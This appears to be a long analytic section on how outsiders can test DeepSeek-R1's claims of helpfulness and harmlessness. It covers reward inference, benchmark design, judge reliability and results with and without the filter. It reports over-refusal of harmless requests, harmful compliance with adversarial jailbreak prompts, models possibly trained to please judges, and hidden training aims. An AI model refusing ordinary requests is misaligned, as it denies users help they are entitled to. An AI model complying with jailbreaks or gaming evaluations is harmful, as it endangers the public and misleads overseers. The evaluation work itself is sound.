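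Another result is that an observer who sees only samples of a system's behaviour, and not its policy, learns nothing about rewards in states that the system can never reach.

Skalse and colleagues also considered comparisons like those in preference pairs, and found that inconsistent labellers are more informative than perfectly consistent ones, provided that their inconsistency follows the Bradley-Terry formula. If 82 labellers in 100 prefer one answer, its reward is about 1.5 points higher, whereas the unanimous choice of labellers who never err shows only which reward is higher. If labellers also compared sequences with different starting points, their choices would determine the total rewards up to a single constant. Preference tuning usually compares answers to the same prompt, so even a developer that published all its preference pairs would leave the constants for individual prompts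 unknown.

These theorems assume unlimited data from a system that behaves exactly as the assumed model of its behaviour predicts. People rarely behave this exactly, as Skalse and colleagues point out, and trained language models don't either.

### Training that stops early

The closed-form solution describes a policy trained to convergence, but developers usually stop well before that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training approaches the Bayesian form only as it converges, and that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. The number of training steps may therefore affect how strongly the reward shifts the policy as much as β does.

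DeepSeek reports a β of 0.001. At the optimum for that value, a reward lead of 0.01 points would multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the model would give the full explanation practically every time. A model that words its answer differently each time has not reached that optimum, unless the reward model scores all the versions within a few thousandths of a point of each other.

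If an outsider found the tuned probabilities from the table in a real model and applied the published β of 0.001, they would estimate a gap of 0.002 points between the refusal and the full explanation, but the true gap could be hundreds of times larger. A published β is useful for converting log ratios into rewards only if there is also reason to think that training converged.

If training stops early, the log ratios can give the wrong order of rewards as well as the wrong size. Suppose the reference model refuses with probability 0.50, recommends the labels with probability 0.49 and gives the full explanation with probability 0.01, and the rewards are again 0, 1 and 2. A basic training step changes each answer's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, in proportion to the answer's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.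 The average reward is 0.51, so the changes are proportional to about −0.26, 0.24 and 0.01. The full explanation has the highest reward, but its logit barely rises because the model so rarely gives that answer. If training stopped after this step, the log ratios would rank the advice about labels first.

This calculation assumes that each of the three answers can change without affecting the others. But a language model uses the same weights for every answer, so rewarding one answer also changes others. If training rewards refusals of questions about making poisons, the model may start refusing the cleaning-products question too, even if the reward model would have given that refusal a low score. An outsider who saw only the new refusal could easily conclude that the reward model had scored it highly.

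### Rewards and references that change

DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps during the first round. Suppose training reached the optimum each time, with the same reward. After the second 400 steps, the probabilities in the original example would be 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, because training would have multiplied the original reference probabilities by exp(*r*/β) twice. An outsider comparing the result with the original reference at β = 1 would find a gap of 4 points between the refusal and the full explanation, when the real gap is 2. After *k* such periods, the effective value of β is β/*k*. The sister model that DeepSeek trained without supervised fine-tuning went through 26 of these periods, according to the step counts in *DeepSeek-R1*.

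The paper does not explicitly repeat the replacement schedule for DeepSeek-R1's final stage. If the schedule carried over, the reference changed at step 1,600, which was 300 steps into the 400 that used the preference rewards. The previous reference would have come from step 1,200. An outsider would then need both checkpoints to apply the formula properly, and DeepSeek released neither.

The log ratio also reflects only the total reward, so it can't show how much each part contributed. DeepSeek published the formula for one part, the language reward, so an outsider who knew the scale could calculate that part and subtract it. If the reasoning before the full explanation were entirely in the target language and the reasoning before the refusal were 80% in it, the language reward would account for 0.2 of a 2-point gap, leaving 1.8. The outsider couldn't divide that 1.8 between helpfulness and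 some undisclosed aim, because any two numbers that add up to 1.8 would fit equally well.

DeepSeek's algorithm removes still more information because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 10 and 20 therefore have the same effect on training as rewards of 0, 1 and 2. To recover the rewards, the outsider needs a separate scale for every prompt as well as a separate constant. The division also makes an answer's effect depend on the other answers in its group, whereas the closed-form solution assumes one fixed reward for each answer.

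### Answers that nobody sees

Anyone with DeepSeek-R1's weights can calculate the probability of any text, including answers that the model would almost never write. When a developer offers only an API (a service that other programs can query) that returns no probabilities, an outsider has to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. This works well for three answers, since ten thousand samples would estimate a probability of 0.53 to within about one percentage point.

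Real answers are long, so exact repetitions are rare. If each token in a 200-token answer had a probability of 0.8, the whole answer would appear about 4 times in 10²⁰ attempts. Outsiders therefore have to group answers into types, such as refusals and full explanations, and compare how common each type is before and after tuning.

Grouping answers by type alters what changes in their frequency measure. Suppose full explanations come in two versions, equally common in the reference model, with rewards of 0 and 4. Their average reward is 2, but with β = 1 the change in their combined frequency would indicate a reward of about 3.3, because tuning strongly favours the better version. A type of answer can therefore become much more common even if most answers of that type have mediocre rewards.

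*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids calculating probabilities by training a new reward model to tell the tuned model's answers from the reference model's, but acknowledges that several rewards could produce the same policy. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) reports the same ambiguity. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) assumes a simple form for the reward and a fixed scale, then estimates a range of plausible rewards and narrows it with more data.

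Drawing more samples from the finished model can reveal its rare answers, but not how the reward model would have scored answers that never came up in training. DeepSeek drew 16 answers to each question, so an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 had about a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group. In the final stage, DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures led to incoherent text. This would have made uncommon answers even rarer. The reward model never scored answers that didn't come up, or any answers to questions outside the training set, so how it would have scored them could not affect the policy. It might rate a dangerous answer very highly without anyone finding out from the finished model.

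### Questions with and without an answer

An outsider can tell which of two answers to the same prompt the total reward favoured if they have the probabilities of both answers before and after training, and some reason to believe that training came close to its optimum. If they also know β, they can tell by how much. If training was short, a large rise in the probability of an already common answer is still fair evidence that the reward favoured it or something similar. A small rise for a rare answer is poor evidence about its reward, which could have been very high.

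Even unlimited samples of a model's answers would not reveal whether the reward model scored any of them as acceptable, or whether it scored one prompt's answers above another's. They also would not show how much of the total reward came from helpfulness and how much from an aim the developer didn't mention. If an undisclosed aim favoured some answers over others, it would normally affect behaviour on the prompts where training applied it, but an outsider would see its effects mixed with those of everything else in training. If a developer claims that 95% of its model's answers received a passing safety score, only the reward model or the training records can confirm the figure.

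How much this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and colleagues observe that it is harmless when all the compatible rewards lead to the same result. Someone who wants to know how the finished model answers questions can study the answers and doesn't need the reward. Someone who wants to predict what the same reward would do to a different reference model needs only the differences in reward between answers, because the unknown constants cancel again. The constants matter if the developer uses the reward model to discard every answer with a score below zero before a further round of fine-tuning. The developer would keep all three answers about cleaning products if their rewards were 0, 1 and 2, but would discard them all if the rewards were −3, −2 and −1.

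## Test the claim of helpfulness

An outsider can test whether the finished model is helpful without seeing the reward model, because the test uses only the model's answers. The evaluator chooses prompts like those users send, has judges compare the model's answers with another model's without knowing which model wrote which, and corrects the results for length and formatting. The test should also include some tasks with checkable answers, and the results should include a margin of error. A careless choice at any of these steps can change a score by more than the difference between two good models.

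### Choosing the prompts

DeepSeek reported DeepSeek-R1's results on two benchmarks of this kind, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes as representative of what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chat model.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard for difficulty. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt by how many of seven qualities it had, such as specificity, complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. The researchers dropped prompts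 that scored below six and drew two from each of 250 topics.

Difficult prompts separate models well. When Li and colleagues compared 20 models, Arena-Hard gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for 87.4% of the pairs, against 22.6% for the older benchmark MT-Bench. But such prompts are not typical. In a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts, only 17.9% had six or more of the qualities. A question asking who was US president in 1975 had four, and the cleaning-products question would probably score little higher. An evaluator who cares about household advice, long conversations or answers in Chinese needs other prompts.

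### Turning comparisons into scores

The simplest score is a win rate against a fixed baseline model. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. For each instruction, it estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions would give a win rate of 60%.

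Arena-Hard's judge chooses from the same five verdicts that DeepSeek-V3 used to label preference pairs. It judges every pair once in each order, for 1,000 judgments per model. Li and colleagues then fit the Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and convert the result to a win rate against GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. A 90% win rate was impressive in 2024 but is much less so now.

Chatbot Arena has no fixed baseline. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes, and the site converts all the votes into ratings. The ratings follow the Bradley-Terry formula on a scale borrowed from chess:

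$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

If model A beats model B in 60% of votes, the formula rates A 70 points above B. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A is 141 points above C and should beat it about 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. This prediction can fail if a single number doesn't describe each model adequately, for example when A is better at code and C is better at letters.

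A win rate of 60% on 500 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points. Evaluators often estimate the margin by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. They should redraw whole prompts rather than individual judgments, because judging the same pair in both orders adds little new evidence. Li and colleagues report margins of 2 to 3 points for most mid-ranked models on Arena-Hard. These margins reflect only random variation in which prompts are drawn. If the judge consistently favors bullet points, adding prompts will narrow the margin without removing that bias.

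### Correcting for length and format

Human and model judges tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues measured how much this affects AlpacaEval by giving the baseline model an extra instruction. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

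$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here σ converts a number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general advantage of model *m* over baseline *b*. The middle term depends on the lengths of the two answers, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, where *s* is the standard deviation of the length difference and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so a large difference in length has little more effect than a moderate one. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others.

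After fitting the formula, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons, which is 0.85 on the logistic scale, and length accounts for 0.5 of that 0.85. The remaining 0.35 corresponds to a win rate of about 59%. With this correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions about detail.

The correction needs both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model always writes long answers, the regression has little basis for estimating how its short answers would have done.

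Li and colleagues extended the method to headings, bold type and lists, and called it style control. Asking the open model Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7. But a version told to use as much formatting as possible scored 44.9 without style control and only 34.9 with it. Heavy formatting may have made its answers worse, or style control may have overcorrected. Evaluators should therefore publish scores both with and without style control.

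### DeepSeek-R1's results

*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for Dev3, the checkpoint from just before the final stage, and for the released model.

| Test | Dev3 | Released model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 62.1 | 87.6 | +25.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 75.6 | 92.3 | +16.7 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 91.0 | 90.8 | −0.2 |
| C-SimpleQA (short factual questions in Chinese) | 66.9 | 63.7 | −3.2 |

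The first two gains are far too large to be chance, since the margins of error on benchmarks of this size are under 4 points. However, we can't tell from their size whether the preference rewards alone caused them. Scores on the tests with checkable answers didn't improve. We would expect this if training made the answers clearer and better suited to the request without adding knowledge, but also if it mainly taught the model to please judges.

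The score on C-SimpleQA may have fallen because the model refused some questions, and a refusal doesn't count as a correct answer. The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave this explanation for the model's lower score than DeepSeek-V3 on the same test, and claimed that the model could have scored above 70% without safety training. Dev3, which had not yet had that training, scored 66.9%. For the claim to be true, the rest of the final stage would have had to add more than 3 points.

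Another checkable test, IF-Eval, measures whether a model follows precise instructions about format. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3, slightly below DeepSeek-V3's 86.1. Following instructions is a large part of being helpful, so R1's lower score should carry some weight against its much better preference scores.

DeepSeek took some precautions against length bias. It gave the judge only the final summary of each answer, without the reasoning, and reported the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. The summaries averaged 2,218 characters on that benchmark, about 8% longer than the baseline's 2,049.

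DeepSeek-R1's answers on Arena-Hard averaged 689 tokens, which the January version of the paper described as concise. Li and colleagues report an average of 423 for the baseline, and only two of the more than 50 models they list averaged more than 689. DeepSeek used the benchmark's original configuration, which has no style control. Length could therefore account for part of the 92.3, but readers would need Dev3's average length to judge how much of the 16.7-point gain it explains.

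### The same rubric in training and testing

Because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the preference pairs with Arena-Hard's judging prompt, a high Arena-Hard score mainly confirms that the training worked as DeepSeek intended. It is not independent evidence that the answers are helpful.

The main problem is that the training and the test miss the same things. If a model stopped saying "I don't know" after training, it could lose something users value, and Arena-Hard probably wouldn't detect the loss, since its prompt gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

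The gains could still be real despite the overlap, because a model that learned to meet the prompt's criteria would be more helpful by most people's standards. The overlap also does not affect MMLU or the other tests with checkable answers.

AlpacaEval offers a rough check because it has its own judging prompt. If fitting the Arena-Hard criteria explained most of the improvement, DeepSeek-R1 should have gained much more on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. Its odds of beating the baseline rose by a factor of about 4.3 on AlpacaEval and 3.9 on Arena-Hard, so the improvement evidently carried over to a different prompt. GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks, however, so the improvement may not carry over to a different kind of judge.

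Changing the judge between training and testing does reduce one known bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judge models favour models trained on data from the judge itself, a model derived from it or another model in the same family. GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 come from different companies, which rules out the most obvious sources of this bias. It could still occur if DeepSeek-V3 was trained on GPT-4's answers.

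Judges may also favour their own company's models, which would have put DeepSeek-R1 at a disadvantage here because OpenAI made both baselines. Based on the ranking shifts listed by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo ranked five OpenAI models on Arena-Hard an average of 0.6 places higher than people did, and four of Anthropic's Claude models about one place lower. Combining its judgments with those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the bias. These figures are only indicative because they cover so few models.

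The source of the training prompts could create another overlap. DeepSeek took its preference prompts from open datasets and consenting users. If those datasets include published Arena conversations, DeepSeek-R1 was trained on prompts much like those in the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates that even limited extra training data from Chatbot Arena can produce relative gains of up to 112% on Arena-Hard.

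### The votes on Chatbot Arena

DeepSeek's best evidence against the alleged overlap is its result on Chatbot Arena itself, where people write their own prompts and judge the answers without a rubric. On 24 January 2025, with style control on, DeepSeek-R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental version of Gemini. A model that had only learned to satisfy one judging prompt would be unlikely to do so well.

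This reply is only partial. The ranking dates from a week after release, when the site had collected relatively few votes on the model. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no Arena rating for Dev3, so the ranking supports the claim that the finished model is helpful but doesn't show how much the final stage added. Voters also judge quickly and may miss errors. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well models do on long tasks with real consequences. Typical users and questions are a reasonable starting point for testing a claim about everyday helpfulness, but the concern about persuasiveness is serious.

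The fairness of the site is also in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a few companies tested many private versions of a model before release and could withdraw scores they didn't like. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best score inflates a model's rating even if all the versions are equally good. If each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models would be overrated by about 20 points, giving it a predicted win rate of 53% against an identical model.

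Chatbot Arena's operators rejected the criticism, replying that they invite every company to submit models and that it isn't unfair if some choose to test more than others. This reply addresses the complaint about unequal treatment better than the one about selection, because picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if every company can do it. The inflation disappears if the site rates the chosen version again using only new votes.

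The dispute does little to weaken DeepSeek's result in particular. The paper found that the site showed proprietary models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, which gave the makers of proprietary models more data to train on. DeepSeek-R1 is an open model, so any such advantage went mostly to its competitors.

### How well judge models agree with people

Most outsiders can't attract thousands of voters, so they use judge models and need to know how often these models agree with people. That rate should be compared with how often people agree with one another. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which two people agreed on about 63% of comparisons with ties included and 81% with ties excluded.

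Recent judge models come close to this. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compares simulated caregivers, and its judge matched the majority of human voters on 81.3% of 400 pairs. In *SABER-Math* (2026), a judge deciding which of two mathematical search results was more relevant agreed with people on 78.0% of 200 pairs, and on 86.3% of those with results at least 50 places apart in the final ranking. A judge model is thus more reliable for finding large differences than for separating two good answers.

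A narrow question helps too. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge model decided whether an answer had one specified fault. The judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. By contrast, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that two people judging the persuasiveness of arguments agreed only 56.0% of the time. Its judge model matched the majority in 72.0% of cases, but this doesn't show that the model is better than a person, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one person's and so easier to match.

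The choice of annotators also matters. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares 54 judge models with three experts on each of 1,994 answers, and acknowledges that its North American annotators may bring their own cultural and linguistic perspectives.

A judge with a high rate of agreement can still be misleading if its errors are not random. If a judge picked the wrong answer in a random 20% of comparisons, even a model that was always better would win only 80% of the time. Random errors pull win rates towards 50%, so they could not have produced DeepSeek-R1's rise from 62.1 to 87.6. A consistent preference for something irrelevant could have produced it, especially if a developer had trained the model to satisfy that preference.

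A benchmark's strong correlation with Chatbot Arena is limited reassurance. Dubois and colleagues found that controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. But they also warn that a feature such as length may predict human preferences at first and stop doing so once developers optimise for the benchmark. When they controlled for length, the models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models that had gone through preference training.

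Adding more judge models has limited benefit because models that judge similarly can all make the same mistake. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, eight judge models agreed on 73.3% of items. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47. A majority vote of the eight predicted people's choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences.

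### A test with a different judge and rubric

An outsider can avoid both of DeepSeek's overlaps by using human judges and giving them no rubric. DeepSeek-V3 is a good model to compare against because anyone can download it and its benchmark scores are in the same paper.

1. Collect 800 new prompts from the people who would actually use the model. Include routine questions, follow-up questions and, if relevant, prompts in Chinese.
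2. Run both models from their published weights, without an external filter. Show judges only DeepSeek-R1's final summary, since its visible reasoning would give it away.
3. Have three people judge each pair in random order and say which answer they would rather have received. Allow ties, and give specialist questions to specialists with time to check the facts.
4. Add tasks with checkable answers, such as code with hidden tests and instructions that a program can verify. Include some questions that nobody could answer from the information given, to see whether the model admits it.
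5. Decide on the analysis before looking at the results. Report the win rate with and without style control, and calculate the margin of error by redrawing whole prompts.

With 800 prompts, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, and the test has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. If that many human judgments cost too much, a judge model from a third company, given a newly written prompt, can judge some of the pairs. The evaluator should first compare the model's verdicts with human verdicts on about 200 pairs.

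The evaluator can predict the result of this test from DeepSeek's published scores. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5 on Arena-Hard and 70.0 on AlpacaEval. By the Bradley-Terry formula, DeepSeek-R1 should beat it in about 67% of direct comparisons based on the Arena-Hard scores and about 75% based on the AlpacaEval scores. New prompts could change these figures somewhat, so the evaluator should also have GPT-4 Turbo judge the same 800 pairs with the Arena-Hard prompt. If GPT-4 Turbo chose DeepSeek-R1 67% of the time and people chose it only 55% of the time, Arena-Hard's method would overstate the model's advantage for these users by about 12 percentage points.

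## Test the claim of harmlessness

A test of harmlessness has to measure both harmful compliance (helping with something dangerous or abusive) and over-refusal (turning down a harmless request) on the same model. As Röttger, Kirk and colleagues point out in *XSTest* (2023), a model that refuses every prompt is harmless but useless. A model that declines to say which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed passes any test that counts only dangerous answers, but the user may go on to mix them.

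*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measures both errors on 21 open models. These four results come from OR-Bench, a prompt set with many harmless requests worded like harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

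Airavata does poorly on both measures and Qwen does well on both. Across all 21 models the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, and Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially uninformative about its harmful compliance. That is a little too strong, since with only 21 models the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. But the table is enough to show that neither rate can substitute for the other.

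A developer adjusting a single model may still face a trade-off. When Röttger and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a standing instruction to be careful, it complied with fewer unsafe prompts, but it also fully or partially refused 18.8% of safe prompts, up from 1.6%.

The model listed as DeepSeek-R1-7B is one of the small models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, not DeepSeek-R1 itself. That fine-tuning used no reinforcement learning, so the model's 29.71% does not measure what the safety reward achieved.

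### What the benchmarks measure

For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 400 harmful text requests and 110 with images. Of the text requests, 200 stand alone, 100 refer to an accompanying passage, and 100 ask for copyrighted material. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise the use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms, and removed or changed those that many people would make for innocent reasons.

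A fine-tuned version of Llama 2 grades most of the answers in HarmBench. It counts an answer as harmful if the tested model clearly tried to do what was asked, even if the result wouldn't work, because the benchmark is meant to measure willingness rather than skill. Copyright requests have a stricter test, in which a program checks whether the answer contains the protected text. HarmBench has no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

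XSTest checks both whether a model refuses safe questions and whether it answers unsafe ones. It has 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe questions that differ from them by a few words. Röttger and colleagues labelled each answer by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and pairs of annotators agreed on 94% to 98% of the answers. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. Any direct attempt at an answer counted as compliance, even if it was inaccurate, so a low refusal rate on the safe questions doesn't show the answers were useful.

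Newer benchmarks grade responses in more detail. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which covers national security and public safety, has a separate list of yes-or-no questions for each prompt. Three judge models from different companies answer every question and explain their answers, and the majority answer counts. A reader can see which dangerous details a response contained, whereas HarmBench gives only one verdict per response.

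Better grading matters because judge models recognise harm much less reliably than refusal. Hasan and Biswas used two judges, whose over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990 across models and benchmarks, but whose harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. The judges differed most on answers that opened with a warning and then gave some help.

A high overall rate of agreement can hide this problem. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two judges graded the same 400 HarmBench answers and agreed on 90.25% of them. One flagged 62 answers as unsafe and the other flagged 49, but they had only 36 in common. Most of the agreement came from the 325 answers that both considered safe. An evaluator with results like these should have people read all 75 answers that either judge flagged, which would take a day at most.

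### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek tested its models as downloadable weights and behind the external filter on its own service. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports these HarmBench scores, where higher is safer.

| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning hidden | 96.3 | 58.0 |
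| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.0 | 67.0 |

On the same test, OpenAI's o1 scored 84.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83.3, Qwen2.5-72B 83.0 and GPT-4o 72.7. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than all four with its filter and lower than all four without it. Only the scores without the filter are evidence of how training changed the model.

The second row shows that in 23% of cases the judge objected to something in the reasoning but accepted the final answer. Anyone who runs the weights can read the reasoning, and according to *DeepSeek-R1* the safety reward covered it too. Therefore, 35.0 is the fairer measure of whether that reward worked.

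DeepSeek also averages HarmBench with five other safety benchmarks, which gives DeepSeek-R1 95.0 with the filter and 85.9 without. These averages are of little use for judging the filter, because the other five scores are the same in both. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 94.8 and 97.5 on those five, which include XSTest. Its XSTest score of 95.3 combines two kinds of error, over-refusals and harmful answers. If the score is a simple average over all 450 prompts, the 21 or so mistakes could be all of one kind or any mixture.

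DeepSeek's in-house test is more informative because it separates unsafe answers from refusals. It has 20 questions on each of 28 topics, all in both Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o marked each answer as unsafe, safe or a rejection. The last column here is 100% minus the two published rates.

| | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
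| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 85.7% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 40.6% |

The filter can only withdraw answers. If DeepSeek filtered the same answers it had tested without the filter, it withdrew 21.7% of them. Unsafe answers accounted for 16.7 percentage points, and answers that GPT-4o had rated safe accounted for the other 5. Nearly a quarter of the withdrawals were therefore unnecessary by DeepSeek's own standard. The test questions are all about risky subjects, so the table doesn't show how often the filter withdraws answers to ordinary requests.

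DeepSeek's commentary doesn't always distinguish the model from the service. DeepSeek says that DeepSeek-R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. With the filter, 6.6% of its answers to these questions were unsafe, a lower rate than for any other company's model in the comparison. Without the filter, 28.9% were unsafe, the highest rate of all the models tested.

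The difference is even larger for adversarial prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. Without the filter, DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of them. With it, the service rejected 87.3% of the prompts, and the rate of unsafe answers fell to 4.3%. DeepSeek sensibly advises anyone who deploys the model to add a similar filter, and in doing so admits that the weights alone are not harmless enough for a public service.

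### How far copyright explains the HarmBench score

DeepSeek attributes DeepSeek-R1's low HarmBench score to poor performance on intellectual property. For example, the model doesn't refuse when asked for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World".

Copyright can explain only part of the result. HarmBench has 400 text requests, and 100 of them concern copyright, so a model that failed only those would score 75. DeepSeek-R1's score of 35.0 means it failed 260 requests. Even if those included all 100 copyright requests, it failed 160 of the other 300, or 53%. With the reasoning hidden, it failed at least 68 of those 300, or 23%.

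This assumes that DeepSeek used all 400 text requests, which the company doesn't confirm. Its rounded scores fit a set of 300 slightly better. If it left out the 100 requests with accompanying passages, copyright requests would make up a third of the test, and DeepSeek-R1 would have failed at least 95 of the other 200, or 48%. Either way, copyright requests account for no more than about half of the failures.

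The grading adds some uncertainty. DeepSeek found HarmBench's grader unreliable and used GPT-4o instead. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) offers some support for this complaint. It reports that HarmBench's grader agreed with a newer one on only 84.8% of 467 answers, although that doesn't establish which was right. DeepSeek doesn't mention whether GPT-4o also replaced the program that looks for copyrighted text. If it did, an answer that attempted the requested lyrics but got every line wrong may have counted as unsafe, though the original test would have passed it.

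An outsider can settle the matter by running the weights on the 300 requests that don't involve copyright and publishing the results by category.

### How many questions are enough

The 25.2% rate on the in-house test corresponds to 282 unsafe answers out of 1,120. If the questions are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.252 \times 0.748}{1120}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 22.7% to 27.7%. But DeepSeek wrote 560 questions in Chinese and translated them into English. A model that gives an unsafe answer in one language will probably tend to do so in the other, and in that case the second version of a question adds less information than a new question would. If the results for the two versions have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\rho}$. It would be 1.6 points for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.8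 points for a correlation of 1, when the test is worth only 560 questions.

Grading errors could matter more. GPT-4o agreed with people 95% of the time, so it may have mislabelled as many as 56 of the 1,120 answers. If all those mistakes went in the same direction, they would shift the unsafe rate by 5 percentage points.

Neither problem changes the conclusion for DeepSeek-R1, because any rate near 25% is high. Sample size matters much more when a developer claims that harmful answers almost never occur. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A test with no failures is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*.

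Several of the models that Hasan and Biswas audited complied with none of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, and the paper reports their compliance rate as 0.00% with a margin of error of 0.00. The usual formula for the margin is unreliable when the observed rate is zero. The true rate could be as high as 1.5% by the 3/*n* rule.

An evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that received a million dangerous requests a year would give 100 harmful answers. The trials also have to differ in substance, because 30,000 rewordings of one question mainly test that question. DeepSeek's largest safety test has 9,330 questions, but they are translations of its original 1,120 questions into 50 languages.

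An evaluator needs even more trials if the judge misses some harmful answers. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, the second judge did not flag 26 of the 62 answers that the first had flagged. If the first judge was right about all 62, the second detects 58% of harmful answers, and an evaluator relying on it would need about 52,000 trials with no flagged answers to rule out the same rate.

### Independent evaluations

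The most prominent outside test of DeepSeek's models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covers DeepSeek-R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and DeepSeek-V3.1. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, but it still complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common adversarial technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

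The page is openly partisan. It quotes the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI's result on this point is close to DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9% for the original DeepSeek-R1.

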